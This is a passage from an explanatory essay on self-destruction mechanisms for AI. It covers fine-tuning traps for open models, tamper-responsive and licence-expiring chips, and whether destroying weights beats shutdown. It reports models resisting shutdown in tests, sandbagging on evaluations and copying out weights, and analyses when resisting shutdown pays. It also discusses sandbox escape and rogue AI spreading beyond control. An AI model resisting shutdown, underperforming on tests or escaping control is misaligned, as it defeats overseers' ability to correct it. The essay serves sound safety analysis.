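How completely these models collapse is less clear. One sample answer consists almost entirely of the word "error". But Yi and colleagues take a reported rise in collapse loss during harmful training as a sign that the trap is working. By their definition, a collapsed model has a low collapse loss, so the curve presumably shows some other measure of lost ability.

Self-Degraded Defense is much simpler. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to respond to dangerous questions with good answers to unrelated ones. If asked how to bully a child online, for example, the model might give a short biography of J. K. Rowling. To replace these answers with harmful ones, an attacker has to train the model to make them less likely. Because they are fluent and informative, like the model's ordinary output, suppressing them should damage its general ability. *SDD*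 supports this with a theorem, but the theorem shows only that such damage can happen under certain conditions in a simplified model.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, Llama2-7b-chat scored 47.0 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, after SDD training. Malicious fine-tuning reduced this to 29.3, while benign fine-tuning raised it to 49.1. None of the attacked chat model's answers got the highest harm rating, but that measure doesn't count answers with lower ratings. On the base version of Llama2-7b, which had no earlier safety training, between 15% and 21% of answers got the highest rating after an attack. A model that responds to a threat with an unrelated biography is strange to use, so they made a version that begins its answer with a refusal.

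SEAM, CTRAP and SDD all defend against attackers who supply harmful answers for the model to copy. An attacker using reinforcement learning needs only questions and a program that scores answers. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Token Buncher* (Feng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence against this kind of attack, which depends on the model's answers differing from one another. If the answers are all the same, they get the same score, and training has no higher-scoring answer to reinforce.

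Entropy measures this variety. For the model's next word, it is −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible word. Two equally likely words give an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99% to 1% split gives about 0.08. Feng and colleagues prove that the size of the gradient in reinforcement learning can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average entropy. Simply training the model to lower its entropy on a set of harmful questions helped only partly, because its answers to new questions still varied. TokenBuncher therefore uses reinforcement learning itself, rewarding the model for answering harmful questions predictably.

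The defence adds a second mechanism in case the first fails. During defensive training, it adds random noise to the probabilities of words the model would hardly ever use. Normal answers barely change, but an attack that shifts probability towards those unlikely words also amplifies the noise, which turns the output into gibberish.

Across three models and four reinforcement-learning methods, TokenBuncher cut the harmfulness score after an attack by 52.4% and lowered performance on ordinary tasks by about 0.3%. It also kept accuracy on questions that require dangerous specialist knowledge below the pre-attack level. The attack raised an unprotected 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on those questions from 15% to 65%.

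### How well the defences hold up against other attacks

The designers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against, so tests by other teams are better evidence. Feng and colleagues tested CTRAP against harmful reinforcement learning and found that it reduced harmfulness by only 10.1%. CTRAP's designers never claimed that it would stop this kind of attack, and Feng and colleagues were promoting a competing method. The result still matters because an attacker can choose the kind of training, at least when the weights are released.

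Wang and colleagues describe TAR as an improved version of MLAC for large language models. When Chen and colleagues attacked TAR with 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, between 33% and 60% of its answers got the highest harm rating. They too were comparing it with their own method. Wang and colleagues also make the broader criticism that most defences weaken under more intensive training, citing several studies, including work by Xiangyu Qi and others on the durability of safeguards for open models.

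SEAM is partly a reply to that criticism, since more intensive training makes the protected model collapse. Wang and colleagues also tried several attacks adapted to SEAM, and in most of them the model either stayed below a harmfulness score of 10 or collapsed. Some models scored between 9 and 10 on harmfulness, with general scores around 40 or higher. One attack, which removes refusals without retraining the model on harmful examples, worked 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the unprotected model. SEAM's trap depends on the attacker following the harmful gradient, which this attack doesn't do. Further training with more varied refusals lowered the success rate to 36%, which is still far from safe.

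Harmful fine-tuning can also damage a model that has no protection. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned an unprotected model of 7 billion weights on harmful answers, its score on school mathematics problems fell from 89.4 to 33.2 at one common learning rate, but only to 87.6 at a much lower rate. A drop after an attack is therefore evidence of self-destruction only if an unprotected model keeps its abilities under the same attack. Wang and colleagues' comparison meets this condition, because their unprotected model stayed at around 50. Chen and colleagues' main results do not include an unprotected model's general scores after the same training, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall from 47.0 to 29.3 is due to SDD.

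Reinforcement learning largely avoids this damage. After a reinforcement learning attack, the same unprotected model scored 89.2 on the mathematics problems and was more harmful than after ordinary fine-tuning, so a developer who relies on collapse should test for this attack. Feng and colleagues report that TokenBuncher can work together with SEAM when an attacker uses both kinds of training.

### Who can undo the collapse

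Wang and colleagues describe a collapsed model as extremely hard to restore. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama2-7b that SEAM had ruined on 10,000 examples for 50 passes, trying benign data, harmful data and an even mixture. The ruined model's general score was 24.5, and the best result after fine-tuning was 25.8, compared with 51.6 for the original model. The attempt used 50 times as much computing as the attack. They conclude that full recovery might take as many resources as training from scratch.

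The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning does not easily repair the damage. It is weaker evidence of how much a determined engineer could repair, because it tested one ruined copy with one set of training settings.

The collapse leaves the published file unchanged, though, so an attacker can copy it again with far less effort than repairing the ruined copy would take. The collapse is therefore reversible for anyone who kept the download or can get another.

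An attacker whose model breaks loses the time and computing spent on one training run. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, harmful fine-tuning of a model with 7 billion weights took about 45 minutes on two high-end chips, so an attacker with the same equipment could make around 30 attempts a day. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of producing a harmful model that still worked, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 87%. The 2% is invented, and the attempts might not be independent, because a good defence might make them all fail for the same reason. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so this kind of defence must be much more reliable than one that destroys the attacker's only copy.

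Henderson and colleagues claimed only to make harmful use harder and more expensive, which describes all these methods better than "self-destruction" does. That may be enough to stop a person with little skill or money, who could otherwise retrain the model in an afternoon with a few dozen examples. It doesn't help if the developer has already released the same model without protection, or if another open model is equally capable.

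### Harmless retraining that might trigger it

Many people fine-tune open models for legitimate reasons, and the mechanism seems to interfere little with this on ordinary tasks. After benign fine-tuning, SEAM's model scored 51.8 on medical questions, compared with 51.2 for the unprotected model, and 17.3 on school mathematics, compared with 18.8. CTRAP's model averaged 40.7 on the same kind of mathematics, the same as the model without CTRAP.

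Sensitive but harmless material is a harder case. The power utility's security staff might want to train a model on reports of past attacks on electricity grids, which resemble instructions for carrying one out. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test by training the SEAM model on 2,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Its general score rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and the share of safe questions it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. It still refused 98% of unsafe questions.

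This test used a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. When Wang and colleagues used light fine-tuning with openly harmful data, SEAM's general score stayed between 43.6 and 48.6, so light fine-tuning is unlikely to cause a collapse whatever the data. The test does not show what would happen if the utility retrained all the weights on its attack reports.

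Harmful examples can also get into a training set by accident. Wang and colleagues tested this by mixing harmful examples into ordinary data, up to 20% of the total. SEAM's general score was 50.9 before training and 50.8 at the highest proportion. Its harmfulness reached 9.5, compared with 76.6 for the unprotected model. A firm with a few bad documents in its data would probably keep a working model. The model never collapsed in this test, so the protection came from SEAM's resistance to learning harmful answers.

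If a false trigger happened, the utility could reload the original weights and would lose only the training run. Partial damage would be harder to notice than a complete collapse, and therefore more dangerous, because a model that has lost some of its ability can still write fluent advice about which lines to switch. Average scores on general tests might not reveal the loss, so before control-room staff relied on the retrained model, the utility would need to compare it with the original on the utility's own grid records.

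## Should AI chips be able to disable themselves permanently?

Some researchers want AI accelerators that can permanently disable themselves, although the published designs are still proposals. An attacker who ruins a copy of an open model can load the file again, but chips can't be copied, so an attacker who loses one has to buy or steal another. A chip that stops when its licence expires would deal with much of the theft and smuggling, and it could start again after a mistake. The case for permanent damage is strongest when the chip's owner is willing to open it up and remove its limits.

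### Stolen, smuggled and altered chips

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the rules. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a shell company typically imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on. The article cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

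Once a chip is in the wrong hands, its maker can't reliably shut it down remotely. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that the new owner can shield the chip from radio signals and keep it off the internet. A mechanism for disabling the chip therefore has to work without outside signals.

Physical alteration is a harder problem. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting a small "guarantee processor" beside each accelerator to check that its work follows agreed rules, such as a limit on the size of training runs. They call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research funder, commissioned their report.

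Suppose two countries sign a treaty that relies on guarantee processors. A seal that shows signs of opening may be enough to deter a country from cheating in secret, because it fears discovery. But a country that decides to break the treaty openly can ignore the seal, open the cases, bypass the processors and carry on training. Petrie and Aarne therefore argue that a promise about future use needs an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the limits. With such an enclosure, a country could still leave the treaty but would lose the chips.

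### From a breached case to a dead chip

A tamper response would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the accelerator and its guarantee processor in an enclosure, with a thin conductor running back and forth through the walls.
2. A circuit keeps measuring the conductor's resistance, or its capacitance (how much charge it holds at a given voltage). Drilling or cutting the wall changes the reading. Other sensors look for lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden changes in temperature.
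3. If a reading leaves its normal range, the circuit triggers the response.
4. The device erases its secret keys, permanently disables the accelerator, or does both.

Petrie and Aarne suggest letting several sensors trigger the response independently, so that an attacker can't defeat the system at a single point. This also makes false triggers more likely. With 20 similar sensors that fail independently, false triggers would be about 20 times as frequent as with one.

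Erasing the keys stops a thief from decrypting the weights, but the accelerator's arithmetic circuits still work, so the thief may be able to run another model on them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator send a frequent "all OK" signal so staff can investigate any that go silent. This would keep a compromised chip from going back into service unnoticed, but it would not stop a thief from using the chip elsewhere.

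Three ways to disable the accelerator itself have been proposed. The first uses large capacitors that charge during normal operation and can discharge into the chip at a voltage its circuits can't withstand. A manufacturer could add these without redesigning the main chip. The second uses antifuses, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through the chip and make it work only while they are in a particular pattern. The tamper response would ruin that pattern. The antifuses have to be part of the chip from the start. The third and most experimental option is to put nanothermite, which burns at very high temperatures, on the chip's surface and ignite it with a small electrical pulse.

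The owner can't repair the chip after any of these. A company that can buy chips legally loses the price of one chip and the time it takes to get another, while a smuggler who can no longer find a supplier may never replace it.

### Enclosures that contain their own key

A physically unclonable function (PUF) turns the small, random differences between manufactured objects into a secret key. The object could be a conductive mesh inside the wall of a device's enclosure. Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh's electrical properties, calculates the key from them and uses it to decrypt data it needs. Opening the enclosure damages the mesh, so the device can no longer calculate the right key. This protection works without a battery or an alarm.

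Petrie and Aarne identify several weaknesses. Calculating the key can take seconds, but some attacks require a response within about a millisecond, so the mesh may also need active sensors. While in use, the key passes through wires and temporary storage that an attacker might be able to probe. It could also be hard to make the device tolerate small changes from heat and ageing but still respond to a drill hole.

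A PUF also can't disable an accelerator unless its key protects something the accelerator needs to run, such as its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip). But if all chips of the same type use the same firmware, an attacker needs only one readable copy to get them all working again, and one dishonest employee at the manufacturer could supply it. Burning out the circuits avoids this problem.

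### Heat, power and connections

Tamper-responsive enclosures already exist for small processors that handle encryption keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, they counted four devices on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne think a nation state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and they could not estimate the cost per device.

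An AI accelerator is harder to enclose because it produces a lot of heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate has to be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. A barrier around both has to let air or liquid through without leaving a path for tools. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam with no straight route through it. Radio monitoring would detect a change in the foam's shape and trigger the response. Researchers have built a radio-sensing enclosure but tested its detection only against metal probes. With liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to another loop at the wall.

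The sensors also need power when the chip is unplugged, or a thief could disconnect it and open it without setting them off. A battery solves this until it runs down, perhaps while the chip is in a warehouse. If the device then treats the low battery as an attack, it destroys a chip that nobody has touched, but if it does nothing, a thief can open the chip once the battery is dead.

A further difficulty is that large models run across many accelerators, which constantly exchange data. An enclosure around a single accelerator leaves the cables exposed, so the data on them needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators, would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and that encrypting all traffic to and from the H100's memory would take about 11%. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce both figures.

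Enclosing a whole rack keeps the cables inside and requires less adaptation to each type of chip, but staff can't open the enclosure to replace a failed part without weakening its security. The manufacturer could include spare accelerators, which is easier if the accelerators connect through central switches, as in Nvidia's NVL72 rack, than if they form a grid, as Google's do. An attacker who breaches the enclosure also gets access to every chip inside.

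### Licences that run out

The alternative is to make the chip depend on renewals, as the utility's model could, so that it stops until a new licence arrives. With offline licensing, the chip doesn't even have to be connected to the internet:

1. The chip generates a random number that it will use only once.
2. The owner sends the number to whoever issues licences, such as a regulator. If the network is down, the owner can carry it there on a storage device.
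3. The issuer uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
4. The owner loads the licence, and the chip checks the signature with a public key. The public key can confirm a signature but can't create one.

Each licence matches one random number, so the owner can't use it again or share it with another chip. In earlier work, Petrie proposed adding offline licensing to the firmware of existing chips, because this would be the fastest way to introduce it. But firmware runs the check in one place, which is a weakness. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that replaces the firmware and applies a precisely timed voltage disturbance as the chip checks whether the new firmware is genuine. A chip with no defence against this can wrongly accept the new firmware.

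Petrie's embedded off-switch, proposed in September 2025, would spread licence checking across thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block generates its own random number, checks its own licence and keeps a counter. The counter is zero when the chip powers on, rises when the block receives a valid licence and falls by one with each operation.

Each block also does a small part of the chip's ordinary work, such as sending data left or right, and stops doing it when the counter reaches zero. An attacker therefore has to bypass most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them, whereas in computer security an attacker usually needs to find only one flaw.

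Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so even 10,000 blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. But the blocks would complicate the chip's layout, and a flaw in them could stop legitimate work. They would also have to send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers out of the data centre, which could worry an operator that keeps its systems isolated to prevent leaks.

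Losing a key can make the expiry permanent here too. In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit, where nobody can change it. If every copy of the matching secret key is lost, nobody can issue another valid licence, and all the chips that depend on that key stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Because a thief with the key could issue unlimited licences, Petrie also suggests requiring several parties to approve its use and giving different batches of chips different keys.

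Petrie reports no manufactured chip with these blocks, and his size estimates come from published circuit designs. FlexHEG is a little further along, with a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. If a manufacturer had started in April 2025, when their report came out, the switch would happen between about the start of 2029 and early 2033. They wanted deployment by 2027, so they also considered hardware that operators could add to existing chips.

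### False triggers in a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company runs 100,000 accelerators, and each has a tamper response that destroys it by mistake once per 100,000 chip-years. The expected loss is

100,000 chips × 1/100,000 per chip per year = 1 chip per year

If the mistakes are independent, the company has a 37% chance of losing no chips in a given year. It would lose five or more in only about one year in 270, a level of loss most operators could tolerate.

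Putting the chips in racks of 72, with one tamper response per rack, doesn't necessarily change the average loss rate. If each rack has one false trigger every 100,000 years, the company loses 72 chips about once every 72 years. In practice, a larger enclosure with more sensors would probably have more false triggers.

The calculation fails if one fault can affect all the chips together. Suppose that they run the same firmware, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a firmware fault that makes every chip treat a normal reading as an attack. The expected loss from this fault alone is

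100,000 chips × 1/1,000 per year = 100 chips per year

This is 100 times the loss from isolated mistakes, but the average is misleading because the fault destroys the entire fleet in one year out of 1,000 and nothing in the rest. Over ten years, the company has about a 1% chance of losing everything. To reduce the expected loss from shared faults to one chip per year, it would need to limit fleet-wide faults to one every 100,000 years.

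Testing can't easily show that a fault is this rare. After one year without an incident, the company has 100,000 chip-years of evidence about isolated mistakes, but only one fleet-year of evidence about shared faults. Updating a few hundred chips first would catch some bad firmware, but not a fault that appears only on a certain date, when every chip may already have the update. A shared fault could also have a physical cause, such as a cooling failure that sets off temperature sensors throughout a building.

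If the same fault made the chips reject valid licences, the company would have an outage, but it could recover once engineers corrected the firmware, provided the chips could still accept an update. The extra risk of permanent damage is hard to justify for smuggling, because licence expiry already removes most of the benefit of stealing the chips. In a treaty between rivals, the risk may be justified, because the other side could otherwise take as long as it needed to remove the licence check.

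### Nvidia's objection and the Chip Security Act

The public dispute has mostly been about remote control. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report that China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia about its H20 chips. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips had location tracking and remote shutdown.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., replied in August 2025 with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. He denied that Nvidia's chips contained any of these and argued that they never should, because hackers would eventually find a built-in switch. He cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993 with built-in access for officials. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it undermined users' trust. Reber also rejected the comparison with remotely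 wiping a lost phone, because phone owners control that feature and can choose not to use it.

His objection to a "single point of failure" is a valid criticism of licensing. Petrie's thousands of blocks make the check hard to bypass, but they still depend on whoever holds the signing key. An attacker who took control of the issuer could withhold licences and stop many chips. The objection applies less directly to an enclosure that responds only to its own sensors, because there is no remote command to hijack, though an attacker who could change the firmware might still be able to trigger the response.

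Supporters of the Chip Security Act, a US bill against smuggling, say that Nvidia's objection doesn't apply to it. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes is weaker. The version that Huizenga (2026) offered as an *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* doesn't direct the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch", but the clause doesn't prohibit a manufacturer from building one.

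The bill would require a way to check whether exported chips have reached a prohibited destination. Huizenga's version allows inspections, declarations by trusted companies, or location checks by "ping". In a ping check, a server at a known location sends the chip a signal and times its authenticated reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the US.

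Members of Congress introduced the *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and FastDemocracy's record of the bill shows that a House committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

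On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) describes the software as read-only. It can help locate a chip but can't turn it off.

In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. Her sources were unnamed people familiar with the negotiations. Congress still had to pass the bill. If it does, exporters will need a way to detect diverted chips, but the Act does not direct officials to require a way to disable them.

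## What does destroying a model achieve that switching it off does not?

Most of the mechanisms described so far have a reversible version, such as locking a key instead of erasing it. Anyone who prefers the destructive version has to name a harm that it prevents and the reversible version does not. The argument needs four premises:

1. The model is so dangerous that nobody should run it.
2. If the operator only shuts it down, someone may restart it or steal it.
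3. The operator can't prevent this by guarding or locking the weights.
4. Destruction would reach every copy that matters.

If all four are true, destroying the model removes a risk that shutdown leaves in place. The operator might still be right to keep the model, because the loss from destroying it could outweigh that risk.

In a short essay, *On model weight preservation* (2025), the mathematician Olle Häggström imagines that Anthropic releases a new model and later discovers that it is extremely good at designing biological weapons, attacking computers or improving itself. He says the company should then be able to stop the model at once, and pictures data centres with petrol in their sprinkler systems. If the danger is severe enough, he argues, even keeping the weights may be reckless, because an outsider could steal them or an AI system could copy them out.

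### How well the premises hold up

Häggström expects dangerous abilities to be discovered late because he distrusts the tests that companies run before release. A capable model might deliberately underperform in them, and since GPT-4 people have kept finding new abilities in models months after release. This makes his scenario plausible, but also means an operator who decides to destroy a model may be relying on poor tests. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control and no clear threshold for starting an emergency response.

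The danger also has to be in the weights. Suppose the power utility's model tells staff to switch off the wrong lines because a sensor is broken or an intruder has changed the model's instructions. A replacement model would give the same bad advice. But if a model knows how to make a weapon, every copy of the weights contains that knowledge.

Someone could plausibly restart a stopped model. Häggström recalls that OpenAI retired GPT-4o in August 2025 and soon brought it back because users protested. OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the model for safety reasons, but the episode shows how quickly a company can reverse a shutdown under pressure. Small risks also add up when a model is stored for a long time. If there is a 1% chance each year that someone steals or restarts it, the chance over 30 years is about 26%.

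The operator seems able to prevent this in most cases. A stopped model needs no users and no network connection, so the utility could put the encrypted weights in a safe and the key in another city. A commenter on Häggström's essay similarly suggested keeping the weights of very dangerous models offline in a high-security facility, letting safety researchers study them there, and setting a date for permanent deletion. An operator who rejects such storage has to explain who could get past the guards and how.

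### Theft, seizure and coercion

The guards are not enough in some situations, but theft over a network is not usually one of them. Copying a terabyte of weights at 1 gigabit per second takes more than two hours, and the utility can stop it by unplugging a cable.

Destruction is useful if the thief already has the encrypted file but not the key. While the utility's security device still holds the key, the thief can return for it, bribe an employee or wait for someone to find a flaw in the device. Erasing the key makes the stolen copy useless, wherever it is, which a shutdown can't do. This is probably the best technical argument for destroying a key instead of locking it away.

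If an armed group seizes the utility's site, a shutdown achieves little, because the group can restart the servers and force staff to authorise unlocking the model. Erasing the key in the site's security device would stop them. The utility can still keep the model if it has a backup, with its own key, out of the attackers' reach.

Attackers who threaten a senior manager may gain access to every site, but nobody can hand over a key that has been destroyed. Destroying the key protects the people the model could harm, though not necessarily the manager, since the attackers may not believe that the key is gone. An operator could also use the same function to destroy evidence during a lawful investigation.

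A model may also be so dangerous that the operator never wants to run it again for anyone. The operator then loses much less by destroying it, having already given up the service. Only the model's research value is left to weigh against the risk of theft, so studying the model for a fixed period and then deleting it seems a reasonable compromise. The operator does need to be very confident that it will never want to run the model again.

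### Copies and consequences that survive

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) covers how governments might stop a rogue AI. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California organisation that favours strict limits on AI development. They think shutting down the system is fairly straightforward if it runs only in data centres. If copies have spread to personal computers or to a botnet (a network of hijacked machines), finding them all could be "effectively impossible", and the researchers don't know whether anyone could shut such a system down.

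The case for destroying a model is weak when all its copies are in known data centres, because cutting the power works. It is also weak when the copies are scattered, because erasing the operator's key doesn't affect those that can be read without it.

The benefit of destroying one copy depends on how easily an attacker could find another. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing the operator's copy. If no other copy exists, destroying that copy reduces the attacker's chance of getting the model from 10% to zero. If the attacker also has an independent 80% chance of finding a copy elsewhere, destroying the operator's copy only reduces the attacker's overall chance from 82% to 80%.

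For an openly released model, the chance of finding another copy is close to 100%. Training the model to collapse under harmful fine-tuning doesn't change this, since the attacker can reload the file. Barnett and colleagues add that leaked knowledge of how to build a model is as hard to contain as leaked weights, so destroying a model may only delay an attacker who can afford to train a new one. A leaked file would be much less useful if the model ran only on particular hardware, but Barnett and colleagues rate this idea's technological readiness as "low", the lowest grade they use.

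Destroying a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. If the utility's model has sent harmful switching commands, the lines stay off until staff reconnect them. If it has planted malicious code in a supplier's network, the code keeps running. Barnett and colleagues therefore want separate safeguards in power grids, stock markets and supply chains that limit how far a failure can spread.

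### RAND's last resorts

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI that has spread around the world. He assumes that the AI threatens the survival of the US government or humanity. None of the measures is a self-destruction mechanism, because all three act from outside the AI system, but they show what options remain when a built-in mechanism has failed or never existed.

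The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can ruin electronics. At its peak strength of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But only the area almost directly beneath each explosion gets a field near that strength. Vermeer estimates that exposing the mainland United States to at least three-quarters of the peak field would take 50 to 100 detonations, and exposing a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large data centres may be well shielded too.

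Nobody can find out how well a nuclear electromagnetic pulse would work against an AI without setting one off. Other nuclear powers might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. The pulse would also wreck power and communications that people need, and the AI might still return from backups.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but Vermeer doubts that it would work. One target is the domain name system, which turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Nine of the 12 organisations that run its root servers are based in the United States, so the US government might be able to act quickly. But stored records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Another target is the system that directs traffic between networks. The government would have to control nearly all the largest network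 providers at once, and most of them are probably foreign. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and several hundred undersea cables. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without the internet to coordinate their work.

Vermeer's third option is to release specialised AI programs that use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, or that find and delete it. He calls this speculative and warns that people could lose control of these programs too.

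He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable and that prevention matters most. If the authorities can identify specific targets, he suggests they might cut the power to a group of data centres or a region instead of using a pulse. Even in a catastrophe, then, an ordinary shutdown is preferable if it can reach the system, and if it can't, the destructive options are also unlikely to stop the system completely.

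### What the operator loses

The most visible loss is the model's service. The utility would have to run its control room without the model after either a shutdown or destruction, but if the model had been destroyed, the utility couldn't bring it back once engineers had fixed the problem.

Destruction also removes evidence. Logs record what a model did, but investigators need the weights to find out what it would do if the question, data or instructions changed. Without the weights, the utility might never learn whether the fault came from the original supplier, from its own fine-tuning or from an intruder. Other operators of the same general model would want to know too, because their copies might have the same fault.

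The weights could also help identify who was responsible for an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises simulated a meeting of senior US security officials after rogue AI agents had launched a global cyberattack. Identifying who was behind the attack emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it. Before the weights are destroyed, an operator could record a hash, a short code calculated from them. Investigators could later use the hash to recognise an exact copy elsewhere, but not to recognise a slightly altered copy or study how the model behaves.

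Destroying a model also removes the operator's chance to correct a mistake, and mistakes may be common if dangerous models are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in 100 is dangerous enough to destroy, and that a test flags 90% of those models but also 5% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 models, the test would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 safe ones, so about 85% of the flagged models would be safe. After a shutdown, the operator can test a flagged model again and restart it if it passes.

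### Systems that want to be off

Some models have tried to avoid shutdown or replacement in artificial tests. More capable ones might succeed, so a stopping mechanism shouldn't depend on the model's cooperation. Conitzer considers the opposite case, a system whose main goal is to be shut down.

He imagines the AI inside two nested sandboxes, or restricted computing environments, with a shutdown button between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. The AI has a second goal, to be useful to people, which it pursues only if it can't reach the button. Developers design the inner sandbox so that any worrying ability would let the AI out. For instance, they could set up a public website and open the inner sandbox whenever someone visits the site. An AI that gained unrestricted web access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting the site,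 could then press the button immediately. A weaker AI would give up on the button and do its work.

Conitzer sketches an informal proof that this would prevent dangerous AI, in order to show how much it has to assume. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level at which:

- any AI at or above that level can escape the inner sandbox;
- developers test an AI between the two levels before they try a stronger one;
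- that AI immediately escapes and presses the button;
- the developers then stop making stronger AI.

If these assumptions hold, nobody reaches the dangerous level. Conitzer considers them strong assumptions. He worries in particular that developers would restart the system with a stronger inner sandbox each time it shut itself down.

Permanent destruction would help only a little with that problem. It would stop developers from restarting the same system, but they could still train a stronger one, so the last assumption would be no safer. Permanent destruction would also worsen another of Conitzer's worries, that people might depend on such a system for years before it found a way to shut itself down. If the weights survived, people could at least study what had happened and perhaps restart the system in an emergency.

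Permanence can also change a system's incentives, depending on its goal. A system that aims never to run again has a reason to prevent a restart, perhaps by sabotaging its backups before it presses the button. This reason would be weaker if the button destroyed every copy. Conitzer suggests a narrower goal, to press the button and thereby shut down. A later restart wouldn't frustrate that goal, so destruction would add nothing.

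For a system whose goals require it to keep running, permanence makes resistance more worthwhile. Let *V* be the value that the system's goals assign to continuing, and *A* the value they assign to accepting the shutdown. Resisting succeeds with probability *s* and costs *k*, and failure leads to the same shutdown as accepting. Resistance then pays if

*s*(*V* − *A*) > *k*

Suppose *V* is 10, *s* is one half and *k* is 1. If shutdown means destruction, *A* is 0 and the left side is 5, so resisting is better. If shutdown means storage with a good chance of running again, *A* might be 9. The left side would then be 0.5, so accepting shutdown is better.

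Alexander and Simon make this argument without the numbers. They propose a legal guarantee that any suspension will preserve the system's weights and state, last for a limited time and be open to review. They expect the system to lose much less by accepting shutdown under this guarantee. This works only if the system has long-term goals and believes the guarantee. A system trying to finish a task by Friday gains almost nothing from being restarted next year, so for that system *A* is near zero even if its weights are preserved.

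### Keeping weights for the model's sake

In November 2025, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to keep rather than destroy the weights of its released models and those with significant internal use. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons: some models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, some users miss old models, researchers may want to study them, and the models might have interests that matter morally. Anthropic calls the last reason the most speculative. It also interviews models before retiring them, and Claude Opus 3, retired in January 2026, was the first to go through the full process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

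The 2025 commitment marks a change of emphasis. *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) reported that Anthropic's safety policy at the time committed the company to halting training, or even deleting weights, if it couldn't meet certain standards. The 2025 commitment contains no exception for a dangerous model.

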